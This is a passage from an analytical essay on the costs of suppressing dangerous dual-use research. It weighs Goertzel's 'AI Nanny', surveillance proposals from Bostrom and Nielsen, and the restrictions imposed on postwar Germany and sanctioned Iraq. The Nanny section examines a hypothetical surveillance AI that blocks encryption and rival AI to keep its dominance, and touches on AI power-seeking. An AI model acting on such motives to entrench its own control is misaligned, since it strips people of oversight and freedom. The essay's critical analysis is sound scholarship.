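Closing a field can also be expensive for the enforcer. Restricting another country's industry, as outsiders tried to do in Germany and Iraq, may take an occupying army or years of sanctions. In the example with a harm of 50,000, an enforcer with a w of 0 would go back to the chokepoint if suppression cost it more than 100.

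The figure for residual risk is even less certain. Kurzweil argued that broad bans drive work underground, where no law-abiding people are left to notice it. If suppression left three times the residual risk that the example assumes, or 0.3 per cent, its total cost to the narrow enforcer would be 170, more than the chokepoint's 150. The entanglement argument can therefore fail even for an enforcer that cares only about preventing the harm.

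### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Human officials with narrow instructions still face pressure when they harm people. Companies lobby them, patients go to the newspapers, courts overrule them, and a minister who closes a popular industry may lose an election. These pressures usually keep a government's w above zero. The designer of an artificial enforcer could accidentally set w to exactly zero by listing what it must prevent and omitting everything else that people value.

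In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, AI researcher Goertzel (2011) describes an artificial enforcer with a much longer list of goals. He wants to delay the Singularity, when machines more intelligent than people would transform the world unpredictably fast. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans surpass apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, and control a huge number of robots.

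The AI's designers would give it a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

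Goertzel admits that the idea is odious and that it irritates him. He defends it because he thinks nobody can halt technology, small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and governments are too slow to keep watch. He also expects a Nanny to be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that is reliably friendly.

The Nanny has a broad mandate that includes abolishing disease. This gives it a reason to protect medicine, so it would consider some of the benefits lost through suppression. But Goertzel does not say how it should weigh its goals against each other, and none of the goals he lists concerns knowledge for its own sake. Closing a branch of astronomy would barely set back the Nanny's goals unless a strong majority of people objected.

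The list also includes a mandate to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten the Nanny's ability to achieve its other goals. This gives it a second motive for suppression, because almost anything that made people more capable might eventually make them harder to control. For example, better encryption could hide conversations from its surveillance, and a cheaper way to train AI could help someone build a rival. Neither is a weapon, and both have many harmless uses, but the Nanny would have a reason to block them even if it could already stop every biological attack.

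One of Goertzel's replies to critics shows how strong this motive could become. Asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it, he compares the Nanny to a clever person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison holds only while the Nanny stays well ahead. Since the Nanny is not allowed to improve itself rapidly, it can keep its lead only by holding everyone else back.

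Other critics cite the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel replies that this applies mainly to an AI competing with rough equals. The Nanny would have none, because one of its goals would be to prevent any from emerging for 200 years. His reply may explain why the Nanny would not develop a drive for power on its own, but only because its designers would already have given it the goal of remaining dominant.

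The mandate also conflicts with the scheme's purpose, which is to give people time to work out how to build something better. Anyone designing a successor would need to study systems that could replace the Nanny, but those are the systems it must keep people from building. The Nanny would have to distinguish a promising successor from a dangerous rival, perhaps before the designers knew which they had.

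Goertzel regards a permanent restraint on technology as undesirable, and suggests that people could relaunch the Nanny if they still had no solution after 200 years. The abstract of a later version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), includes a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity forever. The benefit forgone depends heavily on whether the restraint is permanent, because a pause delays a medicine that would have come anyway, whereas under a permanent ban nobody ever receives it.

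### Relinquishment or surveillance

Bostrom calls general relinquishment, an end to all scientific and technological research, a "non-starter". He defines technology broadly enough to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people, so stopping it completely would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. Even if that were possible, he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation might itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any permanent ruin of humanity's future potential. In the cost formula, B would then be as large as the worst harms people hoped to avoid.

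This is a strong objection to closing every field but a weaker one to closing just one. The world could lose nuclear physics and still make progress in medicine. Bostrom himself supports limits on particularly dangerous lines of research. His objection becomes relevant again if many fields contain a grave danger and no chokepoint. An enforcer might then close them one at a time, with a good case for each closure, and eventually produce the stagnation that nobody would have accepted all at once.

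Bostrom considers surveillance because it could leave research legal. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or call the police. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. He deliberately gives the device an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", to remind readers how else a government could use it.

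Bostrom calculates that if the cost of watching one person fell to about $140 a year, governments could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at that price, because it would also prevent ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He does not predict when or whether the price will fall that far.

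In the formula, the Panopticon has a high C, a low r if it works, and a fairly low B. An enforcer with a w of 0 would therefore choose it over closing the laboratories only if it reduced the risk enough, or saved enough on policing, to justify the expense. The main reason to spend $1.1 trillion watching people instead of stopping their work is that the work is valuable.

The formula also omits the harm enforcement does to people whose activity continues. A biologist under the Panopticon keeps her job but can no longer have a private conversation. Bostrom also warns that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and people who knew they were on record might become bland and cautious. An analyst could count these losses as part of B, but an enforcer with a w of 0 would still ignore them.

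Without universal surveillance, frightened governments might imprison people before they attempt an attack. Bostrom considers a policy of locking up anyone who, on unreliable evidence, seems more than 1 per cent likely to attempt to destroy a city. At exactly 1 per cent, the authorities would imprison 99 innocent people for every real attacker. He thinks the public would probably support something similar after losing several great cities. He also mentions a milder policy of only denying such suspects the materials and equipment they would need. This would help where a chokepoint exists but not against a bomb made from household goods.

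A government that waits until a danger is obvious may not have time to build the system. Bostrom suggests that building it could take years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but a future ruler could then switch it on for other reasons. Bostrom argues, however, that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic. That is possible, but it would also give whoever rules during the next panic a finished system.

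### If the enforcer can tell uses apart

A sufficiently capable AI might make broad suppression unnecessary. Narrow bans are expensive largely because inspectors cannot easily tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory. An AI that could do so cheaply would reduce both the enforcement cost and the residual risk of a targeted ban. Suppose it reduced the enforcement cost to 40 and the residual risk to 0.05 per cent. With a harm of 50,000, the targeted ban would cost 65 and suppression 70, so even an enforcer with a w of 0 would choose the targeted ban. Its advantage would grow with the size of the harm.

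Similarly, Goertzel doubts that government agencies could enforce Kurzweil's narrow limits on technology, but thinks an AI Nanny might. On this view, the Nanny would help keep bans narrow, at least for technologies that did not threaten its own position.

AI is already making some restrictions narrower, but it has not solved the hardest cases. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a small example. A better classifier let the company stop diverting most everyday health questions to a weaker model, but the company still diverted professional work in virology and toxicology, where dangerous and useful requests are most alike.

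Intelligence gathering may not be enough to solve the problems of enforcing a ban on dual-use technology. When two people do the same work for different reasons, the enforcer has to learn what they intend, which may mean reading their messages and listening to their conversations. The harder it is to tell dangerous uses of a technology from legitimate ones, the more of people's private lives the enforcer must examine. This surveillance could eliminate everyone's privacy even if it spared nearly all legitimate research.

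People would also try to deceive the enforcer. They could divide a project into pieces that each look innocent, or finish all the lawful preparation before taking the illegal step. Someone might train as a virologist for good reasons and turn violent ten years later, so there would be no hostile intention to detect during the training. The enforcer would make false accusations too. If it watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would accuse 8,000 innocent people daily. Nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent if real attackers were much rarer than that.

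Finally, people might resist, and surveillance could turn some of them into the attackers it was meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković points out that membership of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual depends partly on what people have lived through. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of people. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

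A novel is weak evidence about how many people would react in this way. Bostrom could also answer that if halving the apocalyptic residual reduces the danger only slightly, doubling it would not increase the danger much. But that reply works only if nobody knows how many attackers a technology requires. If a weapon destroys one city at a time, doubling the number of attackers could double the number of cities destroyed. Resistance can also come from ordinary people who want their privacy back, and an enforcer busy hunting for missing tags has less time to look for bombs.

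Ćirković would rather map technologies in advance. Researchers would chart how each invention depends on others and mark the dangerous branches so that governments could steer away from them. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about general relinquishment to giving up on repairing a car because one doesn't understand its thousands of parts. A good mechanic knows how the parts fit together and can find the fault without replacing the whole car. Such a map might reveal chokepoints and so reduce the cost of narrow bans. Ćirković expects critics to call the task too complex, and replies that people have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them. That is true, but it doesn't show that this task is feasible. The map would also help anyone looking for a weapon, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

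### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen considers whether surveillance has to be so oppressive. He doubts that any benefit is worth living under Big Brother and suspects there are other ways out, though he does not choose one. But he thinks it worth asking whether somebody could design a surveillance system that made people freer, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would have to guarantee liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science and technology, and still detect and suppress catastrophic threats.

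Nielsen uses "provable" to mean mathematical proofs where they apply, for instance to a piece of software, and very strong practical safeguards everywhere else. He thinks a mathematical proof of the whole system is impossible, as it is for anything in the real world. The designers would have to show that the system could not do certain things, no matter who ran it.

Nielsen is encouraged by how badly governments have designed surveillance. They have usually built it with little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and seldom allowed competition. Nobody has seriously tried the obvious improvements, so he expects some to work. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most of its targets, yet technology companies have done much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000.

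That comparison offers limited reassurance because, as Nielsen says, Apple has no power of life and death over him. An enforcer that had to stop attacks would need the power to break into buildings and arrest people, and that power made the Stasi's files so dangerous.

Bostrom proposes a partial design called "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a given decision, with names and faces removed where possible. An AI inspector could in principle expose less information than a human one. It could search an entire laboratory, report only whether it had found a violation, and then delete everything else. That would ease the worry about military and commercial secrets that has obstructed inspections of biological facilities.

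The laboratory's owners would still have to trust that the inspector deleted what it saw, and their government would have to trust whoever built the inspector. Requiring five bodies to approve every search would make abuse harder, but it would also make it harder to stop an attack that is hours away. Bostrom suggests there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and hard to abuse, but leaves open how likely one is to be achieved in practice. Nielsen says that designing one would take extensive further work. At present, limited surveillance is a research programme that may one day offer an alternative to suppression.

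### Losing the defences too

Closing a field removes protection as well as danger. Vaccines, antiviral drugs and tests for new diseases all come from the biology that an enforcer would shut down to prevent biological weapons. If an attack happened anyway, or a new disease appeared naturally, people would have less protection.

An enforcer that treats H as fixed will therefore underestimate the losses from suppression. Suppose that closing biology raised the harm from a successful attack from 50,000 to 200,000, because nobody could make a vaccine in time. The enforcer's loss under suppression would then be 220 even with w = 0, compared with 150 under the chokepoint. Even an enforcer with a narrow mandate has a reason to keep defences, provided it looks far enough ahead to see that suppression would remove them.

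But it gives no reason to keep defences against anything outside the mandate. An enforcer with orders to prevent biological attacks might keep the smallpox vaccine but shut down malaria research. The enforcer would count deaths from a weapon in H and deaths from ordinary disease in B, which it ignores, even when the same laboratory could have prevented both.

Suppression can also prolong the danger. If the example's residual risks are yearly, the targeted ban has about a 10 per cent chance of failing within ten years, and suppression reaches the same chance after about a century. If research under the targeted ban produced a complete defence within those ten years, the danger would be over. Under suppression, nobody would develop that defence, so the risk would keep accumulating after the century. The comparison favours the targeted ban only if a good defence is possible, and Bostrom warns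 that it may not be for some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones.

An enforcer could close the field but exempt defensive research. Bostrom favors speeding up mainly protective work, such as monitoring outbreaks and improving air filters. Neither requires growing a dangerous organism, but vaccine research often does. If vaccine laboratories were exempt, violators could claim to be making vaccines, as Biopreparat did, and inspectors would again have to tell honest laboratories from dishonest ones. The enforcer would then lose much of the saving that made suppression attractive.

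### Telling an enforcer what to count

The simplest remedy for a narrow mandate is to tell the enforcer to count the benefits lost through restriction. The United States recently did something like this for nuclear energy. According to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) former mission was to license and regulate civilian nuclear use to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, promote the common defence and security, and protect the environment. It did not mention the benefits of nuclear energy.

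The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the commission to change that. According to the NRC, its mission statement had to specify that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear energy and radioactive materials or their benefits to society. The new statement, which the commission announced in January 2025 (NRC, 2025), says it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use" of these technologies. In November 2025 the commission sent Congress a report, *Mission Alignment* (NRC, 2025), on the new statement and guidance for putting it into practice. Both changes are too recent to show whether the commission now makes better decisions.

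Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, said that the law would erase 50 years of independent safety oversight. He argued that it would make the commission protect not only the public but also the finances of the industry and its investors, and compared this to lax regulation by the Federal Aviation Administration. He was counting from 1974, when Congress decided to split up an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, partly because critics thought it could not do both honestly.

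Lyman's objection would apply to any enforcer that had to count forgone benefits. A company knows what it would earn from a new reactor or drug and can pay people to argue its case, but nobody can argue for an undiscovered medicine. The enforcer may therefore overestimate the benefits that an industry can already sell and underestimate those of basic research, which could make it too lenient with companies and too harsh with universities.

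Even an honest enforcer with a w of 1 would need an estimate of H. In the example without a chokepoint, suppression becomes better for society than a targeted ban when H exceeds about 102,000. If experts' estimates ranged from 50,000 to 500,000, the calculation could justify either policy, and whoever chose the estimate would in effect make the decision. An artificial enforcer like the Nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals, so a mistake in the weight it gives to benefits could last for 200 years. Goertzel hopes that its openness to criticism would help, but admits that it might misinterpret the instruction to be open as well.

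A second approach is to require the least restrictive means. Someone sets a limit on residual risk, and the enforcer must choose the policy that meets it with the smallest loss of benefits. American courts use a similar test when a law restricts certain constitutional rights. The enforcer only has to judge which policy would interfere less with harmless activity, without estimating the value of undiscovered medicines.

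In the example, a limit of 0.5 per cent rules out the targeted ban and selects the chokepoint, which forgoes much less benefit than suppression. The result depends almost entirely on the limit. If it were 0.15 per cent, only suppression would qualify, and the enforcer would have to close the field even if the harm were 50,000 and the total loss to society under the chokepoint were less than a fifth as large. If the limit were zero, no policy would qualify, and an enforcer might keep adding restrictions in the hope of reaching zero. The NRC's old standard of "adequate protection" avoided this problem because it did not demand perfect safety.

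Another approach is to let the public decide, but the result depends heavily on how the rule is worded. Under Goertzel's proposal, the Nanny may do almost anything unless a strong majority would oppose it. Bostrom argues only for the capacity to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Suppose 20 per cent of people want a field of research to continue, 10 per cent want to close it, and the rest have never heard of it and do not mind either way. Goertzel's rule would let the Nanny close the field, but Bostrom's argument would not support this. Bostrom's test protects obscure research much better, though the machinery needed to enforce it could enforce other rules just as well.

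All these rules also depend on which policies the enforcer considers. If it compares only a leaky targeted ban with total suppression, it may honestly conclude that suppression is best for society and meets the limit on risk, and never discover that a chokepoint existed. An enforcer with a w of 0 has little reason to fund a search for other policies, so the people who write its mandate might give that work and its funding to someone else. Lilienthal's consultants looked for a third option in 1946 because they had rejected both inspection alone and a total ban, and they would not have had to enforce either.

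## Broad suppression in practice: Germany and Iraq

The governments that occupied Germany in 1945 had to enforce the policy they chose, and they had already seen a targeted ban fail there. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or aircraft, but left most of the country's heavy industry alone. German officers evaded the treaty for years, partly by testing forbidden weapons in the Soviet Union, and Hitler openly repudiated its limits in 1935. After the Second World War the occupiers restricted much of the economy instead, and the United Nations restricted nearly all of Iraq's trade between 1990 and 2003. If premise 4 is right, such policies should allow less evasion than a targeted ban and burden their enforcers less.

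### The Morgenthau Plan

In September 1944, Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury Secretary, proposed the most drastic policy. His department's programme, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944), would have destroyed Germany's arms industry, divided the country and put the Ruhr, its main industrial region, under international control. Countries that Germany had invaded would have received German factories and equipment. The occupying army would have taken no responsibility for jobs, housing or rationing unless military operations required it.

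The U.S. Treasury Department's *Memorandum From the Department of the Treasury* explains why its officials thought that destroying arms factories would not be enough. Their single objective was to keep Germany from starting a third world war in the next generation. They thought a strong industrial Germany might be ready for another war within 20 to 30 years whatever controls the Allies imposed, so they wanted to remove its chemical, metallurgical and electrical industries. They recommended "seeing how far we can go in making certain" that Germany could not fight, rather than looking for a minimum programme. An enforcer with a narrow mandate would reason in much the same way.

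The officials did consider what other people would lose. They hoped to use German equipment to build up heavy industry in neighbouring countries. They also said it was a fallacy that Germans would starve in a country of farms and light industry, but the memorandum contains no figures to support this.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told President Roosevelt that he was "utterly opposed" to turning the Ruhr into farmland. Germany had been the largest supplier to ten European countries, and he estimated that its industrial trade supported about 30 million more people than its farmland had ever fed. He was willing to supervise the Ruhr's factories, or even give them to other countries, but not to destroy them. He also thought that economic oppression tended to cause war, in which case the policy might increase the risk of war it was meant to remove.

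The British government preferred controls for a more practical reason. According to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1944, General, Volume I*, Britain would have had to do most of the work of enforcing a ban on heavy industry.

### Ceilings on German industry

Roosevelt and Churchill briefly endorsed a version of the plan, but Roosevelt backed away after newspapers reported it, and the Allies never adopted it. Some of its ideas survived in JCS 1067, the order the American Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to their commander in Germany in April 1945. That order, the U.S. government's *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945), barred him from taking steps "looking toward the economic rehabilitation of Germany" beyond what the aims of the occupation required. He could import only what was needed to prevent starvation,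 widespread disease, or unrest that would endanger his troops.

The directive also banned the production of aircraft, merchant ships, aluminium, magnesium, and synthetic oil and rubber. If officials doubted whether equipment from these industries had a permitted use, they were to destroy it.

Its rules on research came closest to closing a whole field. They required the commander to stop all research at first and to shut every laboratory except those that protected public health. Scientists could resume a project only after an investigation established that it would "in no way contribute to Germany's future war potential". Taken literally, that test would have kept most of physics and chemistry shut down, because nobody can prove that a discovery will never help an army. The occupiers did not apply it for long. Universities began reopening in 1945, and in April 1946 the four occupying powers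 agreed on a law that banned applied research in some military fields and required permission in others.

In March 1946 the four powers also adopted a Level of Industry plan, which set ceilings on production. Time reported that the Soviet Union had proposed a steel ceiling of 3 million tons a year and Britain 12 million. The four powers settled on 5.8 million, about a quarter of the prewar level. The gap between the proposals shows how hard it is to decide how much of an ordinary material is consistent with peaceful use.

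Germany as a whole could keep enough capacity to produce 55 per cent of its 1938 output, but the limit for machine tools, which factories use to make other machines, was only 11.4 per cent. The plan banned aluminium, magnesium and two other metals, and the powers intended to end production of synthetic oil, rubber and ammonia once Germany could pay for imports. Officials also had to deal with borderline cases, and in September 1946 the Allied Control Authority (1946) banned river barges and tugs that were strong enough for the open sea.

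### Hoover's report and the cost of relief

President Truman sent former President Herbert Hoover to Germany in early 1947 to look for economic policies that would relieve American taxpayers. Hoover's report appears in the *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947), published by OMGUS, the American occupation authority. He found that the United States and Britain were spending nearly $600 million a year to prevent starvation in their two zones.

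He argued that the Level of Industry plan would make this expense permanent. In 1936 Germany had exported goods worth about $2.7 billion at 1947 prices, of which $1.9 billion came from heavy industries that the plan restricted. Even if every other industry recovered completely, exports would bring in only about $800 million. Germany would need to spend more than $1.25 billion on food and animal feed before it bought any raw materials.

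The plan also made it harder for Germans to grow their own food. At the end of the war, German plants could still produce about 700,000 tons of nitrogen a year, enough to fertilise the country's farms and leave a large surplus for export. The plan would eventually have reduced this to less than 200,000 tons. Hoover calculated that American and British taxpayers were already paying $70 million a year for oil and nitrogen. He thought Germany could have made both itself if not for the plan and the Soviet refusal to cooperate between zones.

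Restricting German industry also hurt Germany's neighbours. They needed German machinery and steel to repair war damage, and some could not get spare parts for German equipment they already owned. Germany had also been a large customer, buying more than half of Turkey's exports and over a third of Greece's. Hoover warned that keeping Germany in economic chains would also "keep Europe in rags". He thought that turning Germany into a pastoral state would require removing 25 million people.

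He considered "war potential" an illusion, because almost every industry can contribute to a modern war. He proposed abolishing the armed forces and arms factories, letting the rest of industry operate freely, and having a control commission watch for violations. He thought that about 40 intelligent people could do the industrial part of this work. That seems far too few for a country of 70 million people, but inspectors might not need to find every hidden workshop if Germany had no army to use the weapons.

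Hoover probably blamed the plan for too much of the existing misery. In 1947 factories in the American and British zones were producing less than half as much as in 1936, so most were far below their ceilings. Bombing, lost territory, a nearly worthless currency and the division of the country had all reduced output, and Hoover himself mentioned most of these. The plan did more immediate harm through uncertainty, because managers did not know which plants the occupiers would remove and therefore which to restart.

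### The reversal of 1947

In July 1947 a new directive replaced JCS 1067, and in August the American and British governments raised the ceilings in their zones. The table gives some of the changes in German History in Documents and Images' *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947). Some of the old limits covered all of Germany, so the real increases were larger than the table shows.

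| Limit | March 1946 plan | August 1947 plan, two zones only |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial capacity | 55% of 1938 output, all Germany | About the 1936 level |
| Steel, per year | 5.8 million tons, all Germany | 10.7 million tons |
| Machine tools, per year | 74 million marks, all Germany | 170 million marks |
| Passenger cars | 40,000, two zones | 160,000 |
| Heavy machinery capacity to be removed | 60% | 35% |

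The two governments had reached much the same conclusion as Hoover. They calculated that if the unrestricted industries alone had to pay for the zones' imports, they would need to raise their exports by about 90 per cent. The governments considered this obviously impractical.

The Allies kept some restrictions on German industry, including the limits on synthetic oil, rubber and ammonia. Explosives plants made up more than three-quarters of the chemical capacity they still meant to remove or destroy. They had given up most of the broad suppression, and what remained was closer to a targeted ban.

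The original ceilings had lasted only 17 months, largely because the enforcers had to feed the people whose factories they were closing. Britain began rationing bread in July 1946, which it had not done during the war, partly because its zone needed grain. In the cost model, some of the forgone benefit had become an enforcement cost, so even an enforcer that cared nothing for Germans would have had to take it into account. Another reason for the change was that the United States wanted a stronger western Europe as its relations with the Soviet Union got worse.

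The plan did not last long enough to be a good test of reliability. West Germany recovered its heavy industry, rearmed in 1955 as an American ally, and did not start another war. That counts against the Treasury's belief that an industrial Germany would be dangerous whatever controls the Allies imposed, though foreign troops stayed in the country and its politics had changed completely.

### Iraq and the 661 Committee

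The embargo on Iraq lasted nearly 13 years. The UN Security Council imposed it in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Its Resolution 661 banned nearly all trade with the country except medicine and some food. After the Gulf War, the Council kept the embargo to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 661 Committee, which had the same members as the Council, decided what Iraq could import.

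From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil through a UN-controlled account and spend the proceeds on civilian goods. Any member of the committee could put a contract on hold without the others' agreement. The reason was often that the goods might have a military use. The United States placed most of the holds and Britain most of the rest. By mid-2002 the contracts on hold were worth about $5 billion.

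In *Cool War* (2002), an article for *Harper's Magazine*, the philosopher Joy Gordon describes how Iraq got permission to buy a sewage treatment plant but not the generator to run it. The United States blocked water tankers during a drought because they might carry chemical weapons, although the UN's arms experts did not object. It also blocked vaccines for children until newspapers reported it.

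The Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001) complains that the American delegate had put on hold two contracts for insecticides to control disease, although the committee had approved similar purchases before. Iraq had a strong motive to make the holds look unreasonable. It had also once run its chemical weapons programme under the name of a pesticide company, so American officials had some grounds for suspicion.

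American-led bombing in 1991 wrecked much of Iraq's electricity system, which powered its water and sewage plants. Holds on generators and other equipment slowed the repairs, and dirty water made people ill while hospitals waited for supplies. In December 2002 the Russian delegate told the Security Council that blocked requests for trucks were seriously hindering the distribution of humanitarian goods, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002). Russia had business interests in Iraq, but its complaint was plausible. Saddam Hussein's government shares the blame, because it rejected a 1991 offer to let it sell oil for food and did not accept one until 1996.

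The committee's members could keep contracts on hold for years with few consequences for themselves. Officials in Washington might have faced awkward questions if a pump they approved had turned up in a weapons plant, but delaying the pump affected Iraq's drinking water, not theirs. Iraq's oil money paid for the food and medicine that did arrive, so the United States and Britain avoided most of the expense that had made them change course in Germany.

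### The disputed death toll

In 1995 two researchers who had worked on a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization suggested in *The Lancet* that sanctions had led to the deaths of 567,000 Iraqi children. One of them withdrew the figure after follow-up interviews failed to confirm many of the reported deaths. The claim seemed to gain better support in 1999, when a large survey by the Iraqi government and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, found that mortality among children under five had more than doubled in most of the country. UNICEF said about 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

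The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli (2017) re-examined these claims in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*. Several surveys after Saddam's fall had found no large rise in child mortality after 1990. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that his government had manipulated the 1999 survey to build opposition to the sanctions.

Their work discredits the best-known estimate of the embargo's harm, but it does not show that the embargo was harmless. Child mortality might have kept falling without it, and the death rate does not count children who catch typhoid from bad water and survive. The episode also shows a practical problem with requiring an enforcer to count forgone benefits. The Security Council depended on Saddam's government for much of its information about Iraqi civilians, and that government had a strong motive to exaggerate their losses.

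### Approval by default

Support for the sanctions weakened as reports of civilian suffering spread, and the UN Security Council narrowed its controls on goods. Since 2000 it had exempted some food, medical and school supplies from the committee's review. The Council's *Draft resolution* (2001) proposed a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses, and the Council adopted a revised version of the list in May 2002. Iraq could then import civilian goods without the committee's approval unless they were on the list.

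Under the new procedure, technical experts from the UN and its weapons inspectorates also became the first to review contracts, checking them against the list. Previously, a single government could stop almost anything. UN News' *Iraq* reports that in October 2002 the committee cleared just under 6,000 items, including basic medicines, paper, clothing, seeds and fertiliser, for approval without review by the inspectors or the committee itself.

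The list was still long, and in December the Council adjusted it again. For certain medicines and chemicals, the Council asked the Secretary-General to work out how much Iraq normally consumed, so that officials would review only orders above that amount. Inspectors had used similar reasoning to expose the weapons plant at Al Hakam. Russia and Syria abstained from the vote, and Russia objected that the list still covered purely civilian goods.

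The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, ten months after the Council adopted the list. That was too short a time to show whether more dangerous goods would have got through.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, a largely American and British team called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons that the two governments had said Iraq possessed. It reported in 2004 that it had found no militarily significant stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. It seemed to have abandoned its biological weapons programme after the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996, but had developed missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. The group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended.

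The import controls cannot explain why weapons that Iraq already had disappeared. Bombing destroyed some facilities in 1991 but missed much of the nuclear programme because the attackers did not know about it. Inspectors then found that programme, supervised the destruction of declared chemical weapons and eventually forced the admission about Al Hakam. Iraq also secretly destroyed some weapons because it feared inspectors would find them.

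The best evidence that import controls helped comes from the four years after December 1998. Inspectors left Iraq that month, shortly before an American and British bombing campaign, and did not return until November 2002. The embargo continued, and the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme or large-scale production of chemical or biological weapons.

But the embargo could have worked both by denying Iraq useful goods and by giving Saddam a reason to behave, because he wanted the Council to lift it. By then, Iraq was often getting around the restrictions. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq earned about $11 billion in illicit revenue under the sanctions, and it traced purchases of missile parts and other military goods from companies in several countries. Saddam's wish to end the embargo may therefore have mattered more than the holds on generators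 and vaccines, though nobody can measure the two effects separately.

Outsiders did not know how well the policy had worked. Without inspectors, American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. Import controls could make rearmament harder, but they could not prove to a suspicious government that Iraq had not rearmed. An enforcer that had to be certain might have kept the embargo indefinitely or gone to war.

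### Skills that survived

Neither policy removed the knowledge needed for weapons. Most of Iraq's scientists stayed in the country, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq's ability to rebuild a nuclear programme faded gradually as the scientists lost practice or moved to other work. In Germany, the Allies spread knowledge while restricting industry. Allied teams studied German industrial technology for two years, and OMGUS notes that most of what they learned was available to the public. Hoover thought disarmament would have to last "a generation or two" for Germany to lose its skill at making war.

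Both countries could also rely on work that continued elsewhere. Iraq imported medicines that foreign companies had developed, and Germans ate grain from American farms. A worldwide ban on biology or computing would leave no outside supplier to make up for the losses, so it could do much more harm than either case suggests. It might also be harder to evade, since Iraq could smuggle in equipment only because others still made it.

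Foreign powers imposed both policies on countries they had defeated in war. The Allies could station troops in Germany, and the Security Council could control most of Iraq's legal oil income. No outside authority has that kind of power over the United States or China. Both policies also targeted states that wanted armies and arsenals. A small group trying to make a single weapon would need far less steel, money and imported equipment than Germany or Iraq did.
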